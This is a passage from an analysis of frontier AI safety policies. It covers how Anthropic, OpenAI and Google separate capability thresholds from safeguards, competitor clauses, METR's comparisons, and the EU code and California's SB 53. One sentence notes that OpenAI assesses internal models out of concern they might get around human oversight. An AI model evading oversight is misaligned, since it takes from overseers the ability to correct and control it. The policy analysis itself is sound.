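Under each of these clauses, the company would change the safeguards but not the threshold. Model A would still be capable of helping novices build a biological weapon, but the company would protect it less. The separation also lets a company strengthen its safeguards. If Anthropic develops a better classifier, it can replace the old one without revisiting its definition of dangerous help with weapons.

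A critic can object that this flexibility gives the public false assurance. People read the threshold because it describes something frightening in plain terms, but their protection depends on the safeguards. A company could keep a strict threshold for years while weakening the safeguards it triggers, and could still truthfully say that its definition of danger had never changed. Anthropic's widening of the insider exclusion in May 2025 shows that such changes can be small, technical and easy to overlook.

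If a company could change its safeguards only by changing the threshold, it would have to reclassify Model A as less dangerous whenever it wanted to relax them in response to a rival, and the record would hide the reason for the change. With separate definitions, the company must leave its finding about the model in place, and anyone who compares two versions of the policy can see that only the safeguards were weakened.

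This defence works only if the company makes the change openly. OpenAI must announce any use of its competitor clause, but it could reach a similar result without invoking the clause or acknowledging a change. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival could make weaker safeguards look sufficient for Model A.

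### What outside comparisons found

METR has compared the frameworks most systematically. The November 2024 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered the three companies, and in a 2025 edition METR counted twelve developers with such policies. METR has a stake in these policies because it first proposed them, and Anthropic thanked it for "substantial advice and collaboration" on the 2023 text.

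In the 2024 edition, METR sorted the policies under eight themes, with separate headings for the dangers they cover, the security of model weights and the safeguards on deployment. All three policies could be divided this way, which suggests that the distinction between hazards and safeguards existed even where a company did not name it. The companies drew the distinction differently, as METR's quotations show. To illustrate capability thresholds, METR quoted Anthropic's definitions of Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards. For OpenAI, it quoted the rule that a model may be released only if it rates Medium or below *after* mitigation, which combines the hazard with the safeguard.

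METR looked for what the policies had in common, which made their links between thresholds and safeguards seem more alike than they were. It concluded that the frameworks "prescribe" security and deployment safeguards for models that approach a threshold. That was true of Anthropic's framework, but Google had not yet decided which safeguards went with which threshold.

Other assessments from 2025 and 2026 each focused on one company: Coggins and colleagues covered OpenAI, Williams and Freund covered Anthropic, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* covered Google. Their methods differed, so their findings cannot be used to rank the three frameworks.

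### What the EU code and California's law ask for

Two sets of public rules now cover the same subject. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, binds large developers.

The EU code and SB 53 both treat thresholds and safeguards as separate things for developers to describe. The safety chapter of the EU code calls for developers to define risk tiers by what a model can do and to outline the safeguards they would need at each tier. It covers safety and security measures under separate commitments. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards in response to those assessments, and how it secures unreleased model weights.

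Neither set of rules requires the kind of separation that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company could use one label for a hazard level and its safeguards, as long as it explained both. Anthropic's 2023 table, with its separate columns for capabilities and measures, would probably have met both sets of rules on this point. They also don't specify which safeguards Model A must have. The EU code comes closer to requiring a link between tiers and safeguards, because it calls for an outline of the safeguards at every tier, but the developer still chooses what those safeguards are.

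METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code. It has separate steps for identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether to accept it. METR warned that the sample may not fully comply with the code.

The companies use other documents alongside their voluntary policies to meet these rules. Anthropic addresses the legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. OpenAI has a separate governance framework for regulators, under which it assesses released models. In some cases it also assesses models used only inside the company, out of concern that they might get around human oversight. If OpenAI kept Model B for its own researchers, the framework's provisions on internal models would matter most.

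SB 53 makes the wording that links capability thresholds to safeguards more important, because a developer must follow the framework it publishes. A developer that promises a particular safeguard for Model A could be penalized for leaving it out, but if it promises only safeguards it considers sufficient, a regulator would have to challenge its judgment. A competitor clause in the framework would presumably also be part of that commitment, so a developer that met the clause's conditions could lower its safeguards without breaking its promise.
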